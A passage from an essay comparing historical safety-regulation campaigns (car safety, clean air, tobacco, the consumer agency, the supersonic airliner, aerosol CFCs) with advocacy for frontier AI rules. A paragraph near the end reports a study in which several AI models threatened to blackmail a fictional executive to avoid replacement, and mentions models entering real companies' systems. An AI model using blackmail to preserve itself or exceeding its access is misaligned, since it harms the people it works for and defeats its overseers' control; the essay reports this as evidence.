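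The fee addressed the free rider problem because a student had to make an effort to avoid paying. But critics could complain that some students paid without meaning to. In 1985 a federal appeals court stopped Rutgers University from collecting such a fee for New Jersey's group, even though students could ask for a refund.

Other groups raised money by post. Public Citizen chose to rely on individual gifts and sales of its publications rather than on foundations. Nader told the Academy of Achievement that his funding included $20 gifts from people who had received a mailed appeal. Small donors can't easily threaten to withdraw their money together, but a group has to keep writing to them, and it may come to favour whatever frightens or angers them most.

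Court-awarded fees were another possible route to independence, but the Supreme Court limited them in 1975. The lawyers who had delayed the Alaskan oil pipeline had asked to be paid for more than 4,000 hours of work, and the Court ruled that judges generally could not award such fees unless Congress had authorised them. Citizen suits under the Clean Air Act still qualified because Congress had written fees into that law.

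Ford began phasing out its support for the law firms in 1979. *Financial assistance for public-interest-group participation in environmental decision making* concluded that Ford's withdrawal and the court rulings had left too little private money for the public to be properly represented. *Public interest law* (1976) had described a few lawyers who doubted that foundations would keep funding them and set up ordinary partnerships that charged citizens' groups modest fees. Public-interest law groups' total income rose by 51% between 1975 and 1983, but prices rose by about 85%, so the groups could buy less than before.

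### The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and tobacco

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, spent about $700 million on tobacco control between 1991 and 2009. It helped start the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids in 1996, and it put about $99 million into state coalitions that pressed for cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws. The foundation could not pay the coalitions to lobby, so they had to find money for lobbying elsewhere.

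The grants were far more than anyone had spent on car safety advocates in the 1960s, and they kept professional staff working on tobacco for the 13 years between the Campaign's launch and the 2009 law. But the state lawsuits and the leaks of industry documents happened in the same period, so it is hard to say how much the grants achieved alone.

The money also raised the question of who had chosen the movement's negotiators. In 1997 Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids joined private talks with the cigarette companies about a national settlement. Many local activists, who had spent years winning smoking laws city by city, had no vote on whether he should take part and were furious that he might trade away smokers' right to sue.

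### Whether the donors distorted the movement

Marian Wright Edelman, who ran a small law group for poor families, said in 1970, "I wouldn't go to Ford for money, because I don't want their conditions." She preferred many small foundations, so that no single one could cripple her group. *Sue the Bastards?*, a 2026 sociology paper based on grant files, argues that Ford's conditions gradually turned EDF from a confrontational group into a business-oriented one. The files may well show pressure, but EDF's best-known embrace of market-based policies came in the mid-1980s, after Ford had begun to withdraw.

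A broader complaint is that foundation money drew talented people into courtrooms and away from organising the public. Lawyers from Harvard and Yale decided what the public interest was, and the public could not vote them out. The groups could reply that a judge would rule for them only if somebody had broken a law, usually one written by elected politicians. They could also say that without unelected advocates the public would often have had none, because of the free rider problem. That reply is a weaker defence of how the groups chose their cases, since a neighbourhood that no donor cared about might never get a lawyer.

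Sabin's *Public Citizens* (2021) makes a different criticism. Nader and the environmental lawyers attacked federal agencies as lazy, incompetent or captured by industry. Their reports often led to reform, but Sabin argues that they also weakened liberals' faith in government and so unintentionally helped Ronald Reagan, who wanted a smaller government.

*Beyond “Big Government”*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, replies that Nader's allies almost always asked for an agency to have more power when they criticised it, and often succeeded. Similar complaints from left and right do not show that one caused the other. The review gives more weight to the argument that the movement's procedural reforms backfired. Environmental review laws, for example, gave citizens a way to challenge harmful projects, but well-funded opponents could use the same laws to delay good ones. AI campaigners might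 face the same problem if they won new rights to challenge a regulator's decisions, because developers could afford to use those rights more often.

### Who funds AI policy advocacy

Most of the money for advocacy on catastrophic AI risk comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology. The totals below include technical research as well as policy work.

- Coefficient Giving, which until November 2025 was called Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the wealth of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given more than $300 million for work on AI risk by the end of 2023.
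- Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It distributed about $34 million in 2025, mostly for AI.
- Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute digital tokens in 2021 that were then worth about $665 million on paper.

Older foundations are starting to fund work on AI too. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, promised $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI, though its main subjects are work, education, culture and democracy.

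Relying on so few donors is risky. In 2022 a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes within months. FTX collapsed that November, the charity's staff resigned, and groups that had hired people based on its promises had to look for money elsewhere. This happened faster than Ford's withdrawal, which took years.

Tax law limits how this money can be used. A private foundation generally cannot lobby or pay a charity specifically to do so, but a charity can lobby within limits. Most charities are under a vague rule that lobbying must not be a substantial part of what they do. They can instead choose a formula that lets them spend 20% of their first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. A charity that spends $2 million a year can then use $250,000 for lobbying, and at most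 a quarter of that for urging the public to contact legislators. The formula caps any charity's lobbying at $1 million a year, while Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026.

Charities can publish research, advise officials who ask for help and go to court without using up their lobbying allowance. Advocates who want to lobby freely need a different kind of nonprofit, such as Public First Action, whose donors get no tax deduction. The rules therefore encourage donors to fund think tanks and fellowships, much as they encouraged the Ford Foundation to fund lawsuits.

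Critics say the money discredits the cause. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies, and quoted people who feared the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative dangers and rules that suited the leading developers. Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic in 2021, so opponents can describe a safety campaign as one group of technology millionaires trying to regulate another.

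Defenders can answer that a donor's wealth does not make an argument wrong, and that the older movements also had donors with awkward ties to industry. The Ford Foundation still owned shares in Ford Motor Company when it launched the NRDC, which went on to enforce the Clean Air Act. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fortune came from Johnson & Johnson, which sold nicotine patches. Polls also show that majorities worry about AI, and most of these people have probably never heard of Coefficient Giving.

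A better test is whether the groups will oppose their donors' interests. The Institute for Law & AI has received money from Open Philanthropy, yet one of its researchers was among the sharpest critics of the federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. That is good evidence that grants haven't silenced the groups, but it doesn't show which proposals nobody worked on because no donor would fund them.

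A paying membership would answer the critics better. If AI groups recruited the same share of Americans as the Sierra Club had in 1990, about one in 450, they would have some 760,000 members. At $30 each, dues would raise about $23 million a year, enough to support several national organisations even if every large donor left.

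## Campaigns that lost under similar conditions

The successful campaigns for safer cars, clean air, safer products and tobacco control all had able leaders and considerable public sympathy. Two well-known campaigns that lost also had plenty of both: one for a federal Consumer Protection Agency, which the House of Representatives rejected in 1978, and one for a bill to tax and regulate tobacco, which died in the Senate in 1998. Leadership and sympathy help explain the victories only if losing campaigns had less of them.

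### Why victories alone mislead

Suppose 100 campaigns seek new safety rules and ten succeed. The figures here are invented.

| | Among 10 winners | Among 90 losers | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Able leader** | 8 | 72 | 10% | 10% |
| **Scandal** | 8 | 18 | 31% | 3% |

Comparing the losing campaigns with the winners shows that a scandal raised the chance of success about tenfold, while having a leader made no difference. Studying only the winners would introduce selection bias, because it means choosing cases by their outcome. Eight of the winners had a leader and eight had a scandal, so the two might seem equally important.

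Nobody has a full list of failed safety campaigns, because many left few records. The defeats of 1978 and 1998 are useful because they closely match two of the victories. Nader and Senator Magnuson wanted both the consumer agency that was defeated in 1978 and the product safety law that passed in 1972. The 1998 bill would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco, which Congress granted in 2009.

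### A consumer agency with wide support

The proposed agency's staff would have argued for consumers when other federal agencies made decisions, but it could not have regulated anyone. Magnuson said a "fighting pike was needed in the carp pond" (Cohen, 2010, *Is It Time for Another Round of Consumer Protection?*). Nader at first expected business to capture such an agency, but by 1977 he was calling it the most important consumer issue of the decade (Calabrese, *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress*).

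Congress came close to creating it several times.

- In 1970 the Senate passed a bill by 74 to 4, but the House did not.
- In the next Congress the House passed one by 344 to 44, and opponents in the Senate talked it to death.
- The same thing happened in 1974, after a House vote of 293 to 94.
- In 1975 both chambers passed a bill, but President Ford said he would veto it.
- On 8 February 1978, with President Jimmy Carter ready to sign, the House voted it down by 227 to 189.

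Support among House members who voted fell from 89% to 76% and then to 45%. Some of the early votes for the bill may have carried little political risk, because members could please consumers while counting on the Senate or the president to stop it.

The public still seemed to want the agency. A Louis Harris poll found 55% in favour and 28% against, according to a 1978 Washington Post article by Mark Green, who ran Nader's lobbying group (reprinted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine, 2022). In 1975 three-quarters of Americans approved of Nader's efforts to keep industry "on its toes", according to Endeavors' *Lobbying America*. Supporters also posted nickels to Congress to show how little the agency would cost. Its planned $15 million budget was about seven cents per American.

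### How business organised in the 1970s

David Vogel's book *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) traces how companies built political strength after their defeats in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Edsall's review in *Business and American Politics* gives many of Vogel's figures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies with registered lobbyists** | 175 in 1971 | 650 in 1979 |
| **Business-related political action committees** | 89 in 1974 | 1,204 in 1980 |
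| **Those committees' contributions** | $4.4m in 1974 | $19.2m in 1980 |
| **US Chamber of Commerce members** | 36,000 in 1967 | 80,000 in 1974 |

The carmakers, which had hardly any presence in Washington in 1966, were part of this change. According to Time's *The Swarming Lobbyists*, General Motors' staff there grew from three to 28, and Ford's grew from three in the early 1960s to 40 by 1978.

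In 1972 the heads of leading companies formed the Business Roundtable, whose members lobbied Congress in person. It recruited only very large firms, which avoided much of the difficulty Mancur Olson had expected in organising business as a whole. Its success was far from obvious at the time. *Shifting Coalitions* (Elinson, 2015) quotes consultants who warned the group in 1973 that business people had a poor record of "sticking together in tough fights". Executives envied the unions and Nader, and copied their methods.

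The Chamber of Commerce organised smaller firms. When a vote was near, it alerted 1,200 local committees with about 100,000 members, who wrote, telegraphed or telephoned their representatives. Its regional offices kept track of people with special influence over each member of Congress, such as a large donor, an old classmate or a former law partner.

Vogel argues that business loses influence when the economy is strong and regains it when the economy is weak. In the prosperous 1960s, voters assumed companies could afford new rules. After the oil shock of 1973, complaints about the cost of regulation became more believable. Elinson thinks the key was cooperation across the Republican coalition, including conservative activists, not just unity among businesses.

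### Why the agency lost

More than 400 companies and trade associations joined a group formed to fight the consumer agency bill. The agency could have taken part in almost any federal decision, so nearly every industry had a reason to oppose it, whereas the 1966 car safety law had threatened four big manufacturers.

The Roundtable hired a service that sent ready-made editorials and cartoons to 3,800 newspapers and weeklies. By the service's own count, papers ran them about 2,000 times, without naming the business lobby behind them. The Chamber publicised a poll in which 81% of Americans opposed the agency. The pollsters had asked about "an additional consumer protection agency on top of all the other agencies", and the Library of Congress judged the question biased.

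This campaign turned an argument about consumers into one about the size of government. Opponents had a serious point. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quoted a member of Congress who found it strange to fix failing federal agencies by adding another. Nick Rahall, a Democrat from West Virginia, said government "should be made better, not bigger" (Office of Congressman Nick Rahall, 1978). Green objected that business was comparing a small office of advocates with the workplace safety agency, which had nine times the budget and could order companies to act. Still, members of Congress told the bill's supporters that they agreed with it but did not want to keep explaining to constituents why it wasn't just more government.

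In spring 1977 two respected moderates, the Democrat Tom Foley and the Republican John Anderson, withdrew their support for the bill. Both had reason to fear a challenge from the right. House leaders then called off a vote planned for November because they expected to lose, which gave business three more months to lobby. Green names ten members who promised their votes in November but did not vote for the bill in February. Even with all ten votes, the bill would have lost by at least 18, although Green says that several other members voted no only after they saw it was failing.

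Nader's *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat* blamed business campaign contributions. Corporate committees gave congressional candidates $937,000 in 1977, surpassing unions for the first time, but that was less than $2,000 per member of Congress. Fear of losing future donations probably mattered more than the money already given. One Florida congressman told Nader that he had no objection to the bill but was afraid the Chamber would run someone against him in the primary.

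Time reported that Nader had lost influence by being self-righteous and by publishing error-filled profiles of members of Congress. Green called this explanation an alibi for members of Congress who had given in to business. The National Association of Manufacturers told its own members that "Business deserves all the credit", according to a column reposted by Common Dreams (2023). The association had an obvious interest in crediting business, and Green had a reason to defend Nader.

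### The 1998 tobacco bill

By 1998 leaked documents and state lawsuits had disgraced the cigarette companies. In June 1997 they had agreed to a $368.5 billion settlement with 40 state attorneys general, parts of which Congress had to approve.

The Senate Commerce Committee, under the Republican John McCain, approved a tougher version by 19 votes to 1. It would have cost the industry $516 billion over 25 years, according to Media Awareness Project's *Smoke Gets in Their Ayes*. The bill would have taxed cigarettes at $1.10 a pack and strengthened the FDA's powers. The companies wanted immunity from lawsuits, but the bill offered only a limit of $8 billion a year on what they would have to pay. They said the bill would bankrupt them and withdrew their support, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill*.

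The companies then spent about $40 million in three months to defeat it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smiles in a Smoky Room* (1998). The Monitor put their advertising at $50 million, and McCain told the Senate that he had heard $100 million (Congressional Record, 1998). Even the largest estimate was only about 0.02% of $516 billion.

The advertisements attacked the bill as a "tax and spend" measure that would not stop teenagers smoking, rather than trying to restore the industry's reputation. The charge was partly fair, because smokers would have paid the tax, about $400 a year for someone who smoked a pack a day. In its own advertisements, the Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the tax would fall hardest on poorer smokers, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*. In James Q. Wilson's terms, the campaign tried to persuade voters that many people, not just a few hated companies,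 would bear the cost. Health groups ran advertisements in reply, but the industry's campaign overwhelmed them, according to CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote*.

Senators helped the industry's argument by fighting over the money. Democrats wanted to spend it on social programmes and Republicans wanted to use it for tax cuts, so the debate did become one about taxes and spending.

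Yet the advertisements may have changed few senators' minds. Earlier in the debate, the Senate had refused by 72 to 26 to remove the tax increase, according to a news story reposted on rave.ca. On 17 June, the bill's supporters failed to end debate by a vote of 57 to 42, three votes short of the 60 they needed.

The campaign seems to have reassured the minority that blocking the bill was safe. Mitch McConnell, who ran the Senate Republicans' election committee, told colleagues that day that the industry would run advertisements supporting those who voted against the bill. He had also advised their leader that voters would not punish them. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-Free Kids Files FEC…* takes this account from The Wall Street Journal. Polls supported McConnell's judgement, since people considered tobacco a pressing problem but generally did not blame politicians for failing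 to solve it.

Supporters may also have asked for too much. Glantz and Balbach write that Congress strengthened McCain's bill until the industry and its allies killed it. The settlements with the states cost the companies less than half as much as the bill would have, and gave the FDA no new powers.

### Comparing the victories and the defeats

Some entries in this table are matters of judgement, especially those on salience.

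| | Cars, 1966: won | Clean air, 1970: won | Products, 1972: won | Tobacco, 2009: won | Consumer agency, 1978: lost | Tobacco, 1998: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scandal** | Yes | Disasters instead | No | Yes, but older | No | Yes |
| **Salience** | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| **Entrepreneur** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Lawsuits** | Yes | Minor | Minor | Yes | No | Yes |
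| **State laws** | Minor | Yes | Minor | Yes | Minor | Yes |
| **Industry split** | No | No | Partial | Yes | Slight | Slight |
| **Organised opposition** | Weak | Quiet | Moderate | Divided | Very strong | Very strong |

Able entrepreneurs led all six campaigns, so that can't explain why four won and two lost. The 1998 bill had a scandal, high salience, lawsuits and state laws behind it and still failed. The strength of organised opposition is the only factor on which both defeats differ from all four victories.

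That pattern could easily be a coincidence. Suppose none of the seven conditions affected the outcome, and each was present in two of the six cases, chosen at random. There are 15 ways to choose two cases from six, so each condition would have a 1 in 15 chance of matching the two defeats exactly. The chance that at least one of the seven would match is about 38%.

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because an opposition can look strong simply because it won. Industries also organise hardest against the bills that threaten them most, and those bills might be harder to pass anyway. The two tobacco bills aren't independent cases, since they were part of one long campaign.

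Other explanations fit only some of the cases. Vogel's theory about the economy fits the defeat of the consumer agency proposal in 1978, but the tobacco bill failed during the boom of 1998 and a tobacco law passed during the deep recession of 2009. His theory concerns business in general, so a single disgraced industry may be an exception. Party control helps explain the tobacco outcomes, because Republicans ran the Senate in 1998 and Democrats held Congress and the White House in 2009. But Democrats also held both in 1978, when the consumer agency proposal failed.

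### Which cases frontier AI resembles

The opposition to frontier AI regulation looks closer in strength to what the two losing campaigns faced. AI developers and investors had lobbyists and super PACs in place before Congress had passed any major AI safety law, whereas the carmakers began to organise seriously only after losing their fight against regulation.

AI looks more like tobacco in 2009 because its industry is divided. Anthropic has supported some binding rules, much as Philip Morris supported the 2009 law. But a split does not guarantee that a campaign will succeed. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite support from Elon Musk and qualified support from Anthropic.

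The opposition to AI rules is also narrower than the opposition that defeated the consumer agency. The FRONTIER Act's main duties would apply only to large developers, and most American companies buy AI instead of building it. A new federal department with power over every use of AI would give many more companies a reason to oppose it.

A narrow bill that raised no revenue would also be harder to attack as a tax. Opponents could still change the subject, for example by arguing that safety rules would help China overtake the United States. In *American Business and Political Power*, Mark Smith argues that companies gain the most influence over laws when they work with groups such as think tanks to shape what people think government should do.

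Some evidence suggests that the AI industry's mobilisation has backfired by making the issue more visible. Public First Action's organisers say that anger at the industry's spending on the Manhattan primary helped the group raise money. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed the Republican backed by AI super PACs "Data Center Darline". The Roundtable's editorials in the 1970s appeared without its name on them, but super PACs have to report their spending, and reporters now track that spending closely.

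The tobacco bill failed despite its visibility because senators who opposed it had little reason to fear the voters. Few members of Congress have yet had to cast a recorded vote on a frontier AI safety bill, so nobody knows whether voters would punish them for blocking one.

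## Winning rules before the harm has occurred

A politician who blocks a safety law has more to fear from voters when people are already dying, as they were from car crashes, smog and smoking. The catastrophes that AI campaigners most want to prevent have not happened, so Congress would have to impose costs based on a forecast. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the older victories are a useful guide.

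Still, small groups have sometimes won when the harm was only forecast. In 1971 campaigners got Congress to stop paying for an American supersonic airliner. In 1978 federal agencies banned most aerosol uses of chemicals that scientists expected to damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light.

### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. People in a strip tens of miles wide along the plane's whole route would hear its shock wave as an explosion, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter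 of the book *Advice and Dissent*.

The physicist William Shurcliff co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 and ran it from home in his spare time. He addressed newsletters to its roughly 4,000 members with a machine he had built from wood, hinges and rubber bands. Once or twice a year he added a note that the league needed money, and members sent about $10,000, which paid for most of the campaign.

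The plane's supporters included Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration and Senator Warren Magnuson, the consumer champion from Boeing's home state. After a vote in 1967, Magnuson boasted that he could have persuaded half of the 19 senators who opposed him if he had needed their votes.

Then the government's own experts turned against the plane. President Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969. Both were unfavourable, but he went ahead with the project and tried to keep the reviews confidential. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led one of the reviews, told Congress that an SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Fifteen economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, publicly opposed the project as a waste of money. Another economist drew a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the plane than their companies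 would receive in contracts. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further spending, as Time's *How the SST Died* reported.

Damage to the atmosphere was a smaller part of the argument. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that water vapour from 500 supersonic aircraft might thin the ozone layer and alter the climate. Congress stopped funding the American plane in 1971, four years before the publication of the atmospheric research that *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) credits with shelving it. *The Great Boomdoggle*, a historical study of the campaign, argues that sonic booms were the key to the victory.

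The economic forecast held up well. Sixteen airlines once had options to buy Concorde, the British and French SST, but only the two countries' state airlines bought any, and the manufacturers built just 20. The ozone forecast was much less reliable. Scientists came to think that nitrogen oxides from the engines mattered more than water vapour, and their models went from predicting ozone loss to a gain in 1977, then back to a loss in 1980. The chemist Harold Johnston, in *Topical Review of Stratospheric Aircraft and Global Ozone*, later reported a calculation that a large fleet would destroy about 15% of the world's ozone. Nobody could test that calculation because no airline ever flew such a fleet.

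The case is an imperfect precedent for AI rules because the SST depended on public funding, and its opponents only had to get that funding stopped. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so campaigners have to get a law passed.

### Aerosol sprays and the ozone layer

The aerosol campaign is a closer match, since it targeted products that companies were already selling at a profit. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled many sprays, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them down and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy thousands of ozone molecules, and the extra ultraviolet light reaching the ground would cause more skin cancer.

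That November the Natural Resources Defense Council asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban the sprays. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, replied that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). A trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

In 1975 a federal task force largely accepted the chemists' theory. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* (Schulz, 1975) explains why the task force thought slow-acting dangers needed different treatment. Public concern is a poor guide to a danger whose effects take decades to appear. The people who enjoy a product may not be the ones it harms. By the time anyone can measure the damage, much of it has happened, and more will follow even if the cause stops. The task force concluded that once officials had reasonable assurance of a future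 harm, they should treat it "as if" it were happening today.

Even so, the task force wanted to wait for a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and the safety commission, or CPSC, voted three to two in July 1975 to reject the petition. The Academy reported in September 1976 that continued CFC use at 1973 levels would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, though the figure could be from 2% to 20%. Nobody had yet observed any loss, because past emissions should have destroyed only about 0.5%, too little to detect when natural levels varied by 5% in either direction.

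The Academy also calculated that waiting two years would do little harm, perhaps fewer than five extra deaths a year after more than a century. Federal agencies still began announcing plans for a ban within a month, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*. Train (1976), by then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explained in *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* that the agencies had to start immediately to finish the rules within two years.

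A ban was also cheap. Sprays without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less, and the EPA estimated that consumers would save $58 million to $240 million a year, while the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million. Oregon had already banned CFC sprays, and Johnson Wax, a large manufacturer, had announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) put CFC emissions from aerosols at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41% before the ban took effect.

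Molina and Rowland were right about the chemistry and later shared a Nobel Prize. But predictions of ozone loss rose from 7% to 16% at the end of the 1970s, then fell to between 2% and 4% by 1983. Once CFC sprays were gone, the public lost interest, and an EPA plan to restrict CFCs in refrigerators and other products stalled. According to *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation*, British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone above Antarctica had fallen by more than 40%. Scientists had not expected a loss so large or so fast. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production.

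A forecast was therefore enough for governments to ban the uses that were easiest to replace, but they restricted the others only after serious damage had been measured.

### What can take the place of a body count

Neither campaign could point to victims, but official experts backed both. AI campaigners have many distinguished supporters but no comparable expert consensus. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with them, has dismissed such fears. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome from AI as bad as human extinction.

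Those numbers are alarming, but they are opinions. The Academy could derive its 7% from measured reaction rates and known emissions, and other scientists could check each step. Nobody can yet do the same for the chance that people will lose control of an AI system. Experts agree more on narrower dangers, such as AI helping with cyberattacks, where they can test what a model does.

Warnings from the companies themselves partly make up for this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, whereas DuPont spent years disputing the danger of CFCs. A senator can quote a developer's chief executive against the company's own lobbyists. But the same companies keep building more powerful models, so a sceptic can treat their warnings as advertising or as a bid for rules that suit them. DuPont did promise to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant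 threat, and its critics could hold it to that. Some developers' safety plans contain similar conditional promises.

Laboratory findings have so far persuaded specialists more than voters. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies and gave them access to email. Several often threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Blackmail is easy to understand, but the researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other options, and the executive was fictional, whereas the sonic booms over Oklahoma City broke real people's windows. The 2026 incidents in which models entered real companies' systems are harder to dismiss as artificial, though few people outside those companies felt any effect.

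Some of what AI campaigners want would cost developers little. If a developer spends $10 billion a year, a $20 million programme of outside testing would add 0.2% to its costs. Halting the development of more capable models would be far more expensive, because customers would have no substitute for them. The history of CFCs suggests that governments could adopt testing rules on the basis of predicted harm, but might not impose a halt until the harm was visible.

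Judges may also want proof of past harm. In 1975 an appeals court overturned limits on lead in petrol, reasoning that only past harm could convincingly prove potential harm. The full court reversed that decision the next year. In 1977 Congress explicitly let the EPA restrict substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger the public. An AI law could include similar wording, so that a regulator could defend an order in court before a catastrophe had occurred.

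### Joining forces over present harms

Sonic booms gave people an immediate reason to oppose an aircraft that might also damage the atmosphere. AI campaigners could likewise ally with people worried about data centres or about AI's effects on children and jobs. In March 2026 the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the parents' group Parents RISE! endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. So did Pause AI, which wants to halt frontier development, and Ralph Nader's Center for Study of Responsive Law.

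Unlike most groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such allies have dues-paying members in nearly every congressional district and campaign against harms that a constituent can describe at a hearing. They may also take up the larger cause. In November, Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that fights data centres, published *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026).

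The case against coalitions is that politicians can satisfy the larger partners and ignore the rest. The Nixon administration tried this in 1969 by promising that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. The promise dealt with sonic booms over land but would have left any damage to the atmosphere almost unchanged. The tactic failed partly because the plane was also expensive and noisy at airports, and cancelling it solved all of these problems.

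No single rule would do that for AI. On a rough judgement, some demands would help both sides of a coalition and others only one.

| Demand | Reduces present harms | Reduces catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits of safety plans | Yes, if the plans cover them | Yes |
| Age limits for chatbots | Yes | No |
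| Higher electricity charges for data centres | Yes | Very little |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | No | Yes |

Allies can also disagree. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes a split between construction workers, who build data centres, and white-collar workers who oppose the centres. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that AI companies and unions formed a group in September to work with governments on standards for the centres. Such standards could settle many local disputes without affecting how anyone tests an AI model.

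A bill that tried to please every partner might also unite business against it, as the consumer agency proposal did in 1978. A coalition seems most useful for the first three demands in the table, and least useful if its members promise to support everything the others want.

### China, investors and time

Kennedy and Nixon both defended the SST as necessary to keep America's lead in aviation. Campaigners could reply that Concorde would lose money, and one of Nixon's review panels agreed that the foreign threat was not materialising. A similar reply is much weaker for AI, because advanced models have obvious military and commercial uses and Chinese developers are not far behind American ones.

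The aerosol ban shows that a country can act first, though its companies may lose market share. Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses of CFCs had more than cancelled out the American cut. But American producers now had a reason to want their competitors regulated too, and in 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. It also expected to profit from the substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs.

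A treaty on frontier AI would need fewer countries at first than one on CFCs did. About a dozen countries produced 80% of CFCs, according to Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem* (1982), while companies in the United States and China build nearly all the most capable AI models. But an AI treaty would be harder to enforce, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air anywhere in the world and can't detect a secret training run that way.

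AI's place in the economy is another obstacle. In late 2025 seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Millions of voters own shares through their pensions, so a rule that lowered share prices would hurt many people besides the developers. General Motors was regulated in 1966 despite being the largest American company, but seat belts did not threaten its sales. Investors could probably tolerate compulsory testing too, but they could lose much more from a long pause, because today's share prices reflect expectations of rapid growth.

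The older campaigns also had more time. Four years passed between the founding of Shurcliff's league and the end of the SST, and slightly more between the first warning about CFCs and the aerosol ban. The airliner existed only as designs and a wooden mock-up, and CFCs in 1978 were the same chemicals as in 1974. Over four years, AI developers would replace their models many times, and a law might describe systems nobody used any more. States can move faster than Congress. California's governor signed SB 53 less than 20 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

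Delay is especially risky if the first disaster is very large. Road deaths happened a few at a time, so engineers could study crashes and improve the next year's cars. The Antarctic ozone hole was a shock, but there was still time to respond, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover this century. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before any legislature met, and people might not get a second chance if an AI system escaped human control.

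Sceptics can reply that smaller accidents will probably come first and give enough warning. They may be right, since models already make mistakes that their developers notice and correct. But a small accident helps only if people recognise it as a sign of something worse. Antarctic instruments recorded low ozone in 1981, for example, but nobody raised the alarm for four years.

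## What happened after the laws passed

After the laws passed, federal agencies still had to write standards, defend them in court and check that companies obeyed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) probably achieved the most. The car safety agency began ambitiously but later largely stopped requiring manufacturers to adopt new technology. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) was weak almost from the start.

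### From rules to recalls

Congress expected the car safety agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to work mainly by writing rules. By 1974 the agency had 46 standards, covering nearly every part of a car. Some were ambitious, such as the rule on passive restraints that insurers later fought to save.

The industry challenged NHTSA's rules in court. Mashaw and Harfst report that the agency lost six of the ten cases that judges decided between 1968 and 1978. In Chrysler v. Department of Transportation (1972), an appeals court rejected most of the objections to the first passive-restraint rule but sent it back because NHTSA had not described its crash-test dummies precisely enough. In other cases judges wanted real-world evidence that a device was practical, which NHTSA could rarely provide for technology that nobody yet sold. Companies could also sue before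 a rule took effect, so nobody got the chance to gather that evidence. An industry executive reportedly said that if companies tied regulators up in little things, "they never get to the big ones".

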